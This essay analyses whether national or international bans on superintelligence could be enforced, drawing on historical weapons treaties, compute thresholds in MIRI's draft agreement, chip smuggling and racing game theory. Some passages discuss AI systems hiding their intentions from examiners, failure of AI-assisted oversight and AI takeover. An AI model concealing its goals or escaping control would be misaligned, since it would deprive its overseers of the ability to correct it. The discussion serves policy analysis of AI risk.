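Some opponents of a pause on advanced AI expect it to fail because other countries would keep competing and because the pause would eventually end. One argued in 2023 that a realistic pause would leave out important countries, because each could gain so much money and military power by continuing to develop AI. This opponent predicted that governments outside the pause would try to attract AI investors, and that the researchers who cared least about safety would join foreign laboratories, perhaps working remotely from home. Illegal laboratories, on this account, would use computers abroad to avoid detection.

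If this is right, a builder's *a* would remain large under a national ban, and might even increase because he would have fewer competitors. The ban would also leave the work to less careful people, since the more careful ones would stop rather than move abroad.

Advocates of a ban mostly accept that a ban in one country isn't enough, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty. They would also put advanced chips in supervised datacentres, so a laboratory that moved abroad would still struggle to get the hardware. This works only if the countries with the chips take part. Nathan Labenz signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, but in his introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a debate between Tegmark and Ball, he concedes that a ban by one country carries competitive risks that advocates can't easily dismiss.

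Tegmark's reply concerns China, the country that American opponents of regulation mention most. He distinguishes a race for economic and military dominance, which a country can win with AI tools it controls, from a race to release a superintelligence that nobody controls. He doesn't believe the Chinese Communist Party would let a company build something that could overthrow it. Part of his evidence is an account from Elon Musk, who told him that he had made this point to senior Chinese officials in 2023 and that China issued its first AI regulations within about a month. Labenz notes that the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu also signed the statement. This supports Tegmark a little, though a government could agree about the danger and still trust its own engineers to avoid it.

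The 2023 critic also worried that computing would get cheaper during a pause. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every two and a half years. If that rate continued, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. In the $5 billion example, if the whole development cost went on computing, F would take just under six years to fall below the $1 billion expected from illegal sales.

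Legal builders would benefit too. If governments lifted the pause all at once, companies could afford far larger training runs, and AI might improve too quickly for anyone to find and correct its faults. The critic considered this the main way AI could cause a catastrophe. Ending the pause gradually would help, but the critic doubted that governments would manage it well.

Most pause proposals in 2023 didn't restrict research on new chips. Under Yudkowsky's plan, governments would supervise the chips, so better hardware wouldn't automatically reach AI developers. Governments could release it in stages when the ban ended, but they would have to keep supervising chips for as long as the chips kept improving.

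Another of the critic's arguments is partly out of date, because companies have now released models much stronger than GPT-4. The critic argued that safety researchers learn most by testing ideas on the latest systems, and that a pause would leave them with nothing stronger than GPT-4, which already seemed to behave well. One reader replied that GPT-4's good behaviour proved little, because it was too simple to have the kind of goals that would make a superintelligence dangerous. If a pause began now, researchers could study the newer models, but the general point still holds because they would eventually run out of things to learn from them.

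### A pause that never ends

Another opponent in the same 2023 debate feared that a pause might become permanent, and saw a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. Some moratoriums end quickly, such as the one scientists adopted in 1974 on combining DNA from different organisms. But after the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a plan to close every reactor.

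An AI pause might grow longer in the same way because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. A system could hide its intentions even from people who examined it closely. A longer pause would also lead to a larger jump in capability when it ended, so governments might become more afraid to lift it each year.

The critic thought that a very long pause might require a worldwide police state. Based on one estimate of the human brain's computing, people might eventually train a human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill, and that much computing cost roughly $1 million in 2023. Nobody knew how to train such an AI with so little computing then, but if researchers learned how, inspectors would have to watch far more than a few datacentres. Countries would also be tempted to leave the agreement. They have never eliminated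 tax havens, and a country that developed advanced AI might gain much more than a tax haven does.

Yudkowsky and Soares's answer relies on cutting-edge systems needing many chips. While that remains true, governments can watch datacentres and leave ordinary computers alone. The two propose a ban on research to keep the number of chips high, but the critic regarded much of what it would forbid as ordinary free speech.

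The prospect of a permanent ban would strengthen the argument that a ban removes the market incentive. If investors believed that the ban would never end, they would have no reason to prepare for its repeal. Investors who expect an early repeal will keep their teams together. Advocates therefore face a tradeoff, because promising to lift the ban makes it more acceptable to the public but also gives companies a reason to keep preparing.

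A long ban with a fixed end greatly weakens the incentive to invest at first, but less so as the end approaches. If investors require a 10 per cent annual return, a project that will be worth $15 billion when the ban ends in thirty years is worth only about $0.9 billion today, so few would spend much on it. Five years before the end, it would be worth $9.3 billion. Investors would then have good reason to pay for preparation, and a government would have to enforce the ban hardest in its last years.

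### Bans that end when a product is safe

The FAA's proposal would replace a ban with a safety condition, much as Tegmark wants AI to go through an approval process like the one for drugs. Under his plan, more dangerous kinds of AI would face stricter tests. He says the developer of a nuclear reactor must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before construction starts.

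Tegmark expects such a law to direct the market incentive towards safety. He estimates that leading AI companies spend about 1 per cent of their budgets on safety, far less than drug companies spend on clinical trials. He argues that a drug company respects its safety researchers because they help it reach the market before its rivals.

Suppose $3 billion of safety research would give a company a 30 per cent chance of meeting the standard for the $5 billion machine. Success would be worth $15 billion, so the research has an expected value of $4.5 billion and the company pays for it. If the chance were only 10 per cent, the expected value would be $1.5 billion and the company wouldn't pay. It might do better to spend $500 million on lobbying for a weaker standard, if that also had a 10 per cent chance of success.

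Tegmark thinks companies are a long way from passing the test, because the most popular plan for supervising a superintelligence is so unreliable. Under that plan, AI systems help people oversee stronger ones. He and three students calculated that, even in their most optimistic scenario, humans would lose control 92 per cent of the time. He would happily wait twenty years for a company to pass. Until then the law would work much like an ordinary ban, and companies would make their money from tools such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

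Dean Ball mainly objects that superintelligence is too vaguely defined to ban, but he also argues that researchers can't establish whether such a system is safe without building at least large parts of it. If so, a ban would need an exception for some approved group, which would then have a monopoly on a very powerful technology. Boom had a similar exception for its test flight, but the worst damage the flight was likely to do was break a few windows.

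Having to build first would also weaken the incentive that Tegmark relies on. The company would spend $5 billion to build a machine with a 50 per cent chance of working, and another $3 billion to test it if it worked. It would expect to spend $6.5 billion and, with a 30 per cent chance of passing, to earn $6 billion. Private investors would stay away unless lawful products had already paid for some of the work.

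Ball also doubts that the condition would stay limited to safety. People whose jobs were at risk could use the approval process to block AI systems that endangered nobody. He thinks a panel asked only whether a model would take over the world might approve it unanimously, while a panel that represented unions and other interests might reject it. He predicts that if respected experts designed a good test for catastrophic behaviour, companies would probably run it without a law requiring it.

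Ball's objections make it more likely that a conditional ban would keep investors waiting, though he didn't argue this himself. If nobody can say in advance what evidence would satisfy the regulator, a company can't direct its research towards passing. It can only keep its team together and hope that the rules change. In 1973 the FAA couldn't identify an acceptable level of sonic boom, and it took 53 years to propose one, even though instruments can measure a boom directly.

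Even a clear test may eventually pass a dangerous system if companies can keep trying. Suppose the test wrongly passes 1 per cent of dangerous systems, and companies submit 50 such systems. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. The more money a company can make by passing, the more often it will try, so the regulator would have to limit how often companies could resubmit a system or make each failed attempt expensive.

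## Builders who need no customers

A regulator can hold a company back by refusing it permission to sell, but this doesn't deter builders who don't depend on sales, such as an army developing a missile or a cult that wants to end the world.

Let B be what the finished technology is worth to its builder apart from any sales, expressed in money. Under a ban, he builds if

(1 − p)q(W + B) − pS > F

In the examples so far, B was zero. In the $5 billion example without enforcement, the machine has an even chance of working, and illegal sales would bring in $2 billion if it did, so building would pay from the first day if B were above $8 billion. A ban that eliminated every sale, legal and illegal, could leave B unchanged.

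Governments may want a technology for power or security. They can pay for it from taxes, and because they control the police, they face almost no risk of punishment at home. The only penalties they face are those other governments impose. A group acting from belief may value its goal so highly that no punishment would deter it. A business owner who uses the technology in his own business wants money like any other builder, but he can earn it without selling the technology to anyone.

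### Making money from a machine nobody sells

Suppose an investment fund with $40 billion secretly owns a forbidden AI system that raises its yearly return by five percentage points (the figures are invented). The fund earns an extra $2 billion a year. Ignoring interest and the risk of arrest, it makes the $10 billion that an illegal builder needs to break even in five years. The people who trade with the fund buy and sell ordinary shares at the market price and have no reason to ask how it chose them.

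A drug company could use such a system to decide which molecules to test. It could patent a drug the system found without revealing the system, because the application has to explain how to make the drug, not how the company thought of it. A manufacturer could use the system to design a cheaper engine and sell the engine openly, much as Chinese foam makers sold insulation blown with banned CFC-11.

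A builder who needs no customers earns his money on lawful markets, which seriously weakens the premise that the illegal market is too small to reward building the technology. It also weakens the claim that investors and banks would leave, since they would see only a successful fund or drug company.

Enforcement has to be stricter as well. A 50 per cent chance of arrest and a $1 billion penalty stopped the earlier builder. If the machine is worth $10 billion to the fund, the same enforcement would leave an expected gain of $2 billion before development costs. With the development cost F falling by two thirds a year, building would become profitable after about ten months.

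The profit has limits. A fund that buys many shares in one company pushes up their price, so doubling the fund wouldn't double the gain. Rivals with lawful AI might do nearly as well. If the forbidden system added only one percentage point to annual returns, the fund would need 25 years to make its $10 billion. Unusually good returns also attract investigators, who might discover the system while looking for insider trading. The owner has to pay for development before he earns anything, so he is probably rich and has a lawful business to lose.

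### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, explains that a British draft had also banned research and provided for inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the final text, which left out both provisions.

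The United States renounced these weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks. The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the convention. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production sites. Estimates of its peak staff generally run from 25,000 to 60,000, according to *Will plague and pox be the weapons of choice in future?* in Times Higher Education. Most of the sites worked under civilian cover. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists the Academy of Sciences, the ministries of agriculture and health, and Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation.

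The Russian government still keeps the documents secret, so historians have inferred the motives largely from interviews with former staff. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, finds several reasons for the decision. Supporters of a larger programme could argue for it from within an older one, which dated from 1928. The generals wanted to match American technology and saw uses for the weapons in a war with the United States or China. The large civilian biotechnology industry offered good cover, and the leadership had good reason to expect the programme to stay secret.

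Leading Soviet biologists also pushed for the programme, though they weren't particularly interested in weapons. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and they wanted to bring genetic engineering to the country. They knew that a military purpose was the best way to get the money, and they told the leadership that the Americans were doing similar work. Their incentive was partly financial, but the money came from a state budget, not a market. The forbidden weapons programme helped to pay for ordinary biology, whereas with AI, lawful products could help to pay for a forbidden system.

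The convention may have made the weapons more attractive, because countries that believed nobody had them would not prepare defences. Zilinskas thinks the chance of surprising the United States mattered a great deal to Soviet planners. But because they had to keep the weapons secret, they couldn't use them to frighten an enemy.

False information may have played a part too. American agencies had fed Soviet intelligence false reports of a continuing American programme, including for some time after 1969. Leitenberg concluded from interviews that the reports didn't affect the Soviet decision. But in their book, he and Zilinskas wrote that the reports may have strengthened an existing belief that the Americans had never stopped, according to FAS's review, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

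If each of the programme's 25,000 employees had even a 1 per cent chance of reporting the work, as in the earlier calculation, someone would almost certainly have reported it. In 1984 the United States did accuse the Soviet Union of running an offensive programme (U.S. State Department, 2020). But American intelligence on it had been "meager and often of dubious value" in the 1970s, according to the history that FAS reviewed, and the director of a major institute didn't defect until October 1989. Soviet employees couldn't leave the country freely or talk to an independent newspaper, and even managers at Biopreparat weren't cleared to know about the most important decisions. A dictatorship can therefore keep a large project secret much longer than a company in a free country.

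Exposure didn't end the programme quickly. American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government to close it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, and Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to shut it down, but left the same military officials in charge. Russia also promised to let Western experts into its military laboratories, then dragged out the talks until they collapsed in 1996. The three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014.

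Western governments had more success with the civilian sites. They offered money to convert these sites to lawful work, which gave them access and let them see what the scientists were doing.

### Chemical weapons and inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids states to develop, make, keep or use chemical weapons. Members must declare their stocks and destroy them, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations and watch the destruction. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stocks that members had declared.

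Some members have still cheated. In 2022 the US government said that Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria had failed to keep their commitments (Hernández and Quinn, *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, 2022). The failures ranged from incomplete declarations to attacks. Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined the convention in 2013 and handed over its declared stock.

Inspectors can easily check a warehouse that a government has told them about. A member can demand a surprise inspection of another member's suspect site, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. Stricker (2026), a researcher at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, wants the OPCW to inspect suspect sites in Russia after a European finding against the country. If Russia refuses, she wants members to suspend its voting rights and jointly impose penalties.

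Known violations of the chemical convention since it took effect in 1997 have been much smaller than the Soviet biological programme, which suggests that its inspections help. The comparison is imperfect, though, because by then the Cold War was over, and the largest owners of chemical weapons had less use for them and could rely on nuclear ones.

### A nuclear market whose customers were governments

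Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s, took home designs for enriching uranium, and helped his country build a bomb. From the 1980s he and a network of middlemen sold enrichment equipment and designs to countries including Iran, North Korea and Libya. In October 2003 Western governments seized a shipment on its way to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme two months later. Khan confessed on television in February 2004. Pakistan's president pardoned him, but he still spent five years under house arrest.

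The network was an illegal market, but it needed only a handful of buyers. Libya paid an estimated $100 million or so. Such sales would have been far too small to pay for developing the technology from scratch, but Khan didn't have to, because European companies had developed the original designs and the Pakistani state had paid for his work at home. He was in the same position as the firm that had finished its rocket before the ban. A government that finished a forbidden AI system could create a similar trade, because an insider could copy the system for almost nothing.

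The buyers also needed people who could use what they bought. Libya never managed to get an enrichment plant working.

The main law against the spread of nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a proposed AI treaty, describes the nuclear treaty as a bargain. The states that already had nuclear weapons kept them, and the rest agreed not to acquire them but could use nuclear power. Inspectors check that the states without weapons don't divert nuclear material to make them.

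President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. Nine have them today. Since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built them, and South Africa later dismantled its own. Of the four, only North Korea had joined the treaty before it built a weapon, and it left in 2003.

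Part of this success comes from weak demand, since many governments have no enemy that a bomb would deter, or rely on an ally's bombs. South Korea and Taiwan are better evidence that outside pressure can work, because both started nuclear weapons programmes during the Cold War and stopped under American pressure. Both depended on the United States for their defence, so it could threaten to withhold its protection.

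Pressure failed with Pakistan, which had lost a war to India in 1971 and saw India test a nuclear device in 1974. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who later led the country, had said in 1965 that Pakistanis would eat grass if they had to in order to get a bomb. For a government that feels this way, B exceeds almost any F. After India's test, exporting countries tightened their controls on nuclear equipment, which made a bomb slower and more expensive to build. But Khan's customers could get round the controls by paying more.

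In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the nuclear record pretty good because there has been no large-scale nuclear war in eighty years. They cite the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcing a ban by force, and think eighty years without superintelligence might be enough. But the world has survived nine nuclear powers because a government can own a bomb and decide not to use it, as they themselves point out about North Korea. If nobody can control a superintelligence, its owner has no such choice, so even one owner would be too many.

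### Aum Shinrikyo

Shoko Asahara, a former yoga instructor, founded the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo in 1984. He taught that the corrupt world order would be destroyed and a utopia would replace it. At its height the group had between 10,000 and 60,000 members, many of them young and well educated, and assets of between $300 million and $1 billion.

According to Bleek's *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, the group ran the most extensive biological weapons programme yet discovered outside a government. The programme failed repeatedly, but Bleek concludes that failure didn't deter the group. It also turned to chemical weapons, and in March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve gas. RANE's *Bioterrorism Sudden Death Overtime* (2007) puts the death toll at 12 and notes that Aum had spent millions for this result, while the 2004 Madrid train bombers killed 191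 people with ordinary explosives.

A business would have dropped weapons that cost so much and worked so badly, but Aum had no customers to lose and didn't compare its costs with its income. Punishment came too late to prevent the attack. The police raided Aum's main sites two days afterwards, and Japan hanged Asahara in 2018.

However, secrecy seems to have made the work harder. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, argues that weapons programmes depend on knowledge that is hard to pass on, and that secret programmes suffer most because their members can't share it freely. She finds the same obstacles in Aum's small programme as in larger ones. In the builder's calculation, secrecy lowers q. These obstacles may offer less protection against AI, because a thief who copies a finished model gets a working system even if he doesn't understand how its makers built it.

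Aum couldn't have afforded the $5 billion machine. But if its cost, F, fell by two thirds a year, a group with $1 billion could pay for it after about eighteen months, and one with $300 million after about two and a half years. A rich group that expected superintelligence to create a utopia would then need no customers or outside investors, though it would still need specialists and chips.

### Would governments want superintelligence?

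Governments are the builders with the most money, and a ban's effect on them depends largely on whether they think they could control a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think no government could, and they expect any government that understood this to hold back. They concede that a state might be reckless enough to build one if it believed there was a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance that everyone would die, though they think these odds are badly wrong. In that case, they rely on a coalition of major powers to make clear that it would regard any attempt as a threat to its members' lives and respond with force.

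In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to persuade governments that are less sure of this. The usual argument for racing is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage over every rival. They argue that the same assumption makes racing self-defeating. A rival that believed the United States was about to gain such an advantage might attack American datacentres first. If the rival could steal the research, the United States would lose its lead. An advantage that large would also probably require AI to improve very quickly, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even a controlled system would give a few people enough power to overthrow their own government.

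Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but they give an example of a government that would build superintelligence anyway. The government thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system, but that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build one if the government holds back. If the government considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as human extinction, it chooses the 10 per cent risk.

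Their remedy is to make each side confident that the other will hold back. They describe the race as a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their illustration, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a state thinks there is a chance c that its rival will hold back. On average, it then gets 10c points by holding back and 2c + (1 − c) by racing. Holding back is better whenever c is above one in nine, so even imperfect inspections could provide enough confidence.

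This result depends on the 2 points assigned to racing alone, which in turn depend on how likely the winner is to control what it builds. Suppose a superintelligence is worth 20 points to a state that builds it alone and keeps control, and nothing to a state that loses control. A 10 per cent chance of control is then worth the 2 points in the illustration. The table shows the results for other chances of control, with the remaining numbers unchanged.

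| Chance of keeping control | Value of racing alone | When the state holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | If its rival is more than 11% likely to hold back |
| 30% | 6 | If its rival is more than 20% likely to hold back |
| 45% | 9 | If its rival is more than 50% likely to hold back |
| 95% | 19 | Never |

At 95 per cent the trust dilemma becomes a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each state races whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. The danger of war can turn it back into a trust dilemma. If there is also a 50 per cent chance that a rival's attack destroys the project, racing alone is worth 9.5 points, and the state holds back if it is more than two thirds sure that its rival will too. So Katzke and Futerman's argument can apply even to a government that is confident of control, but that government needs much better evidence that its rival will hold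 back.

Nora Belrose, who warned in 2023 that a pause would send AI research abroad, expects states to race to build advanced AI. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, she argues that even a country that signed an agreement to pause would stand to gain by continuing in secret. She considers the chemical weapons ban a poor precedent because advanced AI would be far more useful than chemical weapons and probably more powerful than nuclear ones. She also doubts that anyone could persuade every government that AI is as hard to control as pessimists think.

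Belrose herself thinks people can control AI if it improves gradually. Developers can read and change every number inside an AI system, which nobody can do with a human brain. She argues that the usual training method adjusts all those numbers towards the behaviour developers reward, so it would almost certainly weaken any secret plan to harm people. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, a reply to a related essay by Belrose and Quintin Pope, objects that having the numbers is very different from understanding what they do, and that researchers are only slowly learning to interpret them.

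Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Belrose mainly about whether the builder could control a superintelligence. If they are right and governments come to agree with them, B is negative because the machine would kill its owner, so a ban would need little enforcement. If Belrose is right, B may be larger than for any weapon in history, and a ban would be hard to enforce but also less necessary. But *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* argues that even if the technical problem were easy to solve, competition and poor coordination would still be good reasons to fear an AI takeover.

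Governments act on what they believe, so the most dangerous case is one in which controlling a superintelligence is impossible but governments think they can do it. Some American politicians already want to race. In 2024 an advisory commission to Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AI that matches people at most mental work. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* quotes President Trump as saying of the race that "America is going to win it". Neither the recommendation nor the remark is a decision to build a superintelligence that nobody can control, and a country could win a race for useful AI without building one.

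The Soviet programme is also a reason to doubt that a state can be treated as a single, well-informed decision-maker, as Katzke and Futerman treat it. The Soviet Union expanded its biological programme after its main rival had stopped, partly because its scientists wanted laboratories and its generals wanted an advantage. Military officials later habitually lied about it to Gorbachev and the Politburo. A president who understood the danger of superintelligence might sincerely sign a ban and still not know what his country's laboratories were building.

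## The cost of building a forbidden AI system in secret

Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion in 2024 on computing for research and development, the same figure as for the hypothetical machine in the earlier examples. Only about $500 million of this paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data, basic research and similar work.

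A secret builder's development cost, F, depends on how much of this research he can skip. Epoch AI points out that a competitor who learned what had worked at the leading companies could repeat it for a fraction of the original cost. He might pay little more than the cost of the final training run if superintelligence needed only a bigger version of a known system, but if it needed new ideas, he would also have to pay for the experiments that failed.

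OpenAI may not be typical, but *Final training of AI models is a fraction of their total cost* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, have since disclosed their spending on research computing. With their figures included, Epoch AI still found that final training runs account for a minority of the spending.

The most expensive final training run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026. These estimates are very uncertain and cover only hardware and energy. A secret builder would also have to pay staff. In 2024 Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing a leading model, hardware for 47 to 67 per cent and energy for 2 to 6 per cent. If illegality doubled wages, F would therefore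 rise by 29 to 49 per cent.

### Chips, electricity and the chance of being caught

The most detailed plan for finding secret AI projects is in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, published it in November 2025. The treaty measures computing power in units of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip that cost about $30,000 in 2025.

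One critic of the draft cited an estimate that the largest training runs of the time used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At the speed MIRI assumes, about 58,000 H100s could perform that many in 100 days. Buying the chips would cost $1.75 billion, several times the usual estimates for a final run, which include only the share of the chips' cost for the time the run uses them. A secret builder might have to buy all the chips for one project, while a lawful company can rent them or use them for something else afterwards.

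Electricity is a small part of the cost, but the amount used can help investigators find the site. An H100 draws 700 watts, which MIRI compares to the average American home, so 58,000 of them would use as much power as a town, even before cooling. A site like that needs substations and large transmission lines and gives off a lot of heat, all of which satellites can detect.

The chips come from very few places. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Two or three companies make most of the special memory that AI chips need. Aaron Scher, one of the draft's four authors, guesses in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that about three factories make all the main processors, so inspectors could count the chips as they left. China is building its own supply chain, which would give inspectors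 more factories to watch.

Smaller projects are much harder to find. The table gives MIRI's estimates of how long different numbers of H100s would take to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most the draft would allow in one training run. It also gives MIRI's view of how easily governments could find them.

| H100s | Approximate cost of the chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Could governments find them? |
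|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $3 billion | 3 hours | Yes, they are hard to hide |
| 10,000 | $300 million | 1 day | Probably |
| 1,000 | $30 million | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | $3 million | 4 months | With difficulty |
| 16 | $500,000 | 2 years | Not reliably |

The last column contains judgements, not measured detection rates, so it can't give a value for p, the chance of catching the builder. But it shows that a builder who needs fewer chips saves money and is harder to catch.

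A lower risk of being caught can matter far more to a secret developer than the money he saves on hardware. Suppose he would earn $1 billion from illegal sales if he isn't caught and pay a $1 billion penalty if he is. Suppose also that his chance of being caught is 90 per cent with 10,000 chips and 10 per cent with 100 (both percentages are invented). A method that needs only 100 chips would save him $297 million on hardware, and the lower chance of being caught would be worth another $1.6 billion to him.

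### What the draft agreement would forbid

The draft would ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody can test an unfinished system for that, most of the rules concern computing:

- Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and an international technical body would monitor it.
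- Nobody could add more than 10²³ operations of training to a model that existed before the agreement.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection.

The draft would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. Companies could keep running the models they already have, so the agreement resembles the freeze that some campaigners prefer. They could also develop AI for particular purposes, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars.

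The United States and China would run the agreement together, and other countries would join later. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. Both estimates are for matching today's best systems, and nobody knows how much longer a superintelligence would take.

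By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations each, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). The limit in the draft is 10²⁴ operations, so it would forbid companies to repeat work they had already done without causing a disaster. The critic who cited the figure of 5 × 10²⁶ operations objected to this and thought governments could safely allow more, because 16 H100s would need about 1,000 years to match a run of that size at MIRI's assumed speed.

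MIRI doesn't think the models of 2025 were dangerous in this way either. Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a superintelligence, so MIRI chose a limit well below the number used to train the leading models. MIRI also expected methods to improve before any agreement took effect, which would make a model trained with 10²⁴ operations more capable than one trained with the same number in 2025. The paper acknowledges that even this limit is a gamble.

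### Would the cost deter anyone at these limits?

MIRI estimates that a training run of 10²⁴ operations would cost around $1 million. At the same price per operation, a run of 10²² would cost about $10,000. Buying the hardware for the larger run would cost a similar amount. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000, and powering them for two years would add about $30,000 at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour.

These sums would deter hobbyists but almost no companies. Aum Shinrikyo, which had at least $300 million at its height, could have paid for hundreds of runs at the upper limit. A well-funded university laboratory owns about sixteen H100s. The market argument's first premise, that development is expensive, is therefore false at the limits in the draft agreement.

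Builders would still have little commercial reason to break the rules at that scale, because stronger models would already be available. For example, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Someone who secretly trained a model with a quarter of that computing and the same methods would probably have a worse product than the free one, so they would need better methods to make money.

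At these limits, the draft agreement relies on inspectors to find the chips rather than on cost, though MIRI concedes that they probably couldn't reliably find groups as small as 16. An earlier version of the plan set the limit at eight H100s, which Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they admit that this would prevent some people from doing interesting work. They would rather set the limit too low, because they think that setting it too high would kill everyone.

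### Smuggled chips

AI chips already have a large illegal market. *An International Agreement* estimates that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, even though the United States has tried to keep its best AI chips out of the country. At $30,000 each, those chips would be worth between $3 billion and $30 billion, and smugglers presumably charge more.

The estimate is very rough, since smugglers hide their sales and its upper end is ten times its lower end. But even 100,000 chips would be more than enough for one of the largest training runs of 2025 if someone gathered them in one place. Chips scattered among many owners are much less useful, because chips in a large training run must constantly exchange results.

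The trade in smuggled chips counts against the premise that illegal markets stay small, but the smugglers supply an industry that is still lawful. The chips are worth so much because customers can use them to make AI products that they can sell openly. If every country banned advanced AI, the customers would lose that income, and most would have no reason to pay smugglers' prices. Unlike people who buy illegal drugs, they want the chips mainly for what they can earn with them.

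The Chinese government also has little reason to enforce American export rules. If it joined the agreement, it would have to find the smuggled chips and put them under inspection. It could question dealers and repair shops, and employees could report hidden chips in return for protection. The smuggling record is therefore better evidence of what happens when one country restricts chips than of what would happen if every country did.

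The chips that smugglers have already delivered are a more lasting problem. Their owners have already paid for them, so they would need to spend less to complete a forbidden project, as with the rocket firm that had finished its development. This advantage would shrink because AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years. But better methods could make an old chip more useful for building a dangerous system, even as it became worthless to an ordinary business.

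MIRI considered a plan to destroy AI chips and close the factories that make them. A country that later broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. MIRI decided against this because people would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because it thinks governments can monitor most of the chips. But if the chips and factories remain, a government could leave the agreement, or break it openly, with the hardware already in place.

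### How long development stays expensive

Catching up to any given level of AI ability costs less each year, because improved methods reduce the number of operations needed. Leading the industry, however, is getting more expensive. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Much of that money pays for larger models and for serving more customers.

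Once a ban stopped companies from training larger models, the falling cost of reaching a given ability would matter most. *An International Agreement* relies on a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about three each year. MIRI says newer data point to a much faster decline but gives no figure.

The table starts from $1 billion, roughly what Epoch AI expected the largest training runs to cost by 2027. The threefold rate comes from Ho and colleagues. The sixfold and sixteenfold rates are assumptions, included to show the effect of a much faster decline.

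| Years since the ban | Threefold decline | Sixfold decline | Sixteenfold decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $333 million | $167 million | $62.5 million |
| 2 | $111 million | $28 million | $3.9 million |
| 3 | $37 million | $4.6 million | $244,000 |
| 4 | $12 million | $772,000 | $15,000 |
| 5 | $4.1 million | $129,000 | $950 |

If the cost fell threefold a year, the project would still be too expensive for most people after five years, but thousands of companies could afford it. If the cost fell sixteenfold a year, a student could afford it by then. The cost would drop below $500,000, the price of the 16 chips that anyone could own without inspection, after about seven years at the threefold rate, four at the sixfold rate and less than three at the sixteenfold rate.

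The builder would also become harder to find over time. A $1 billion budget spent entirely on H100 chips would buy about 33,000 of them, which governments could probably locate. If the number needed fell threefold each year, he would need about 1,200 after three years, and MIRI is unsure whether governments could find that many. After five years he would need fewer than 140.

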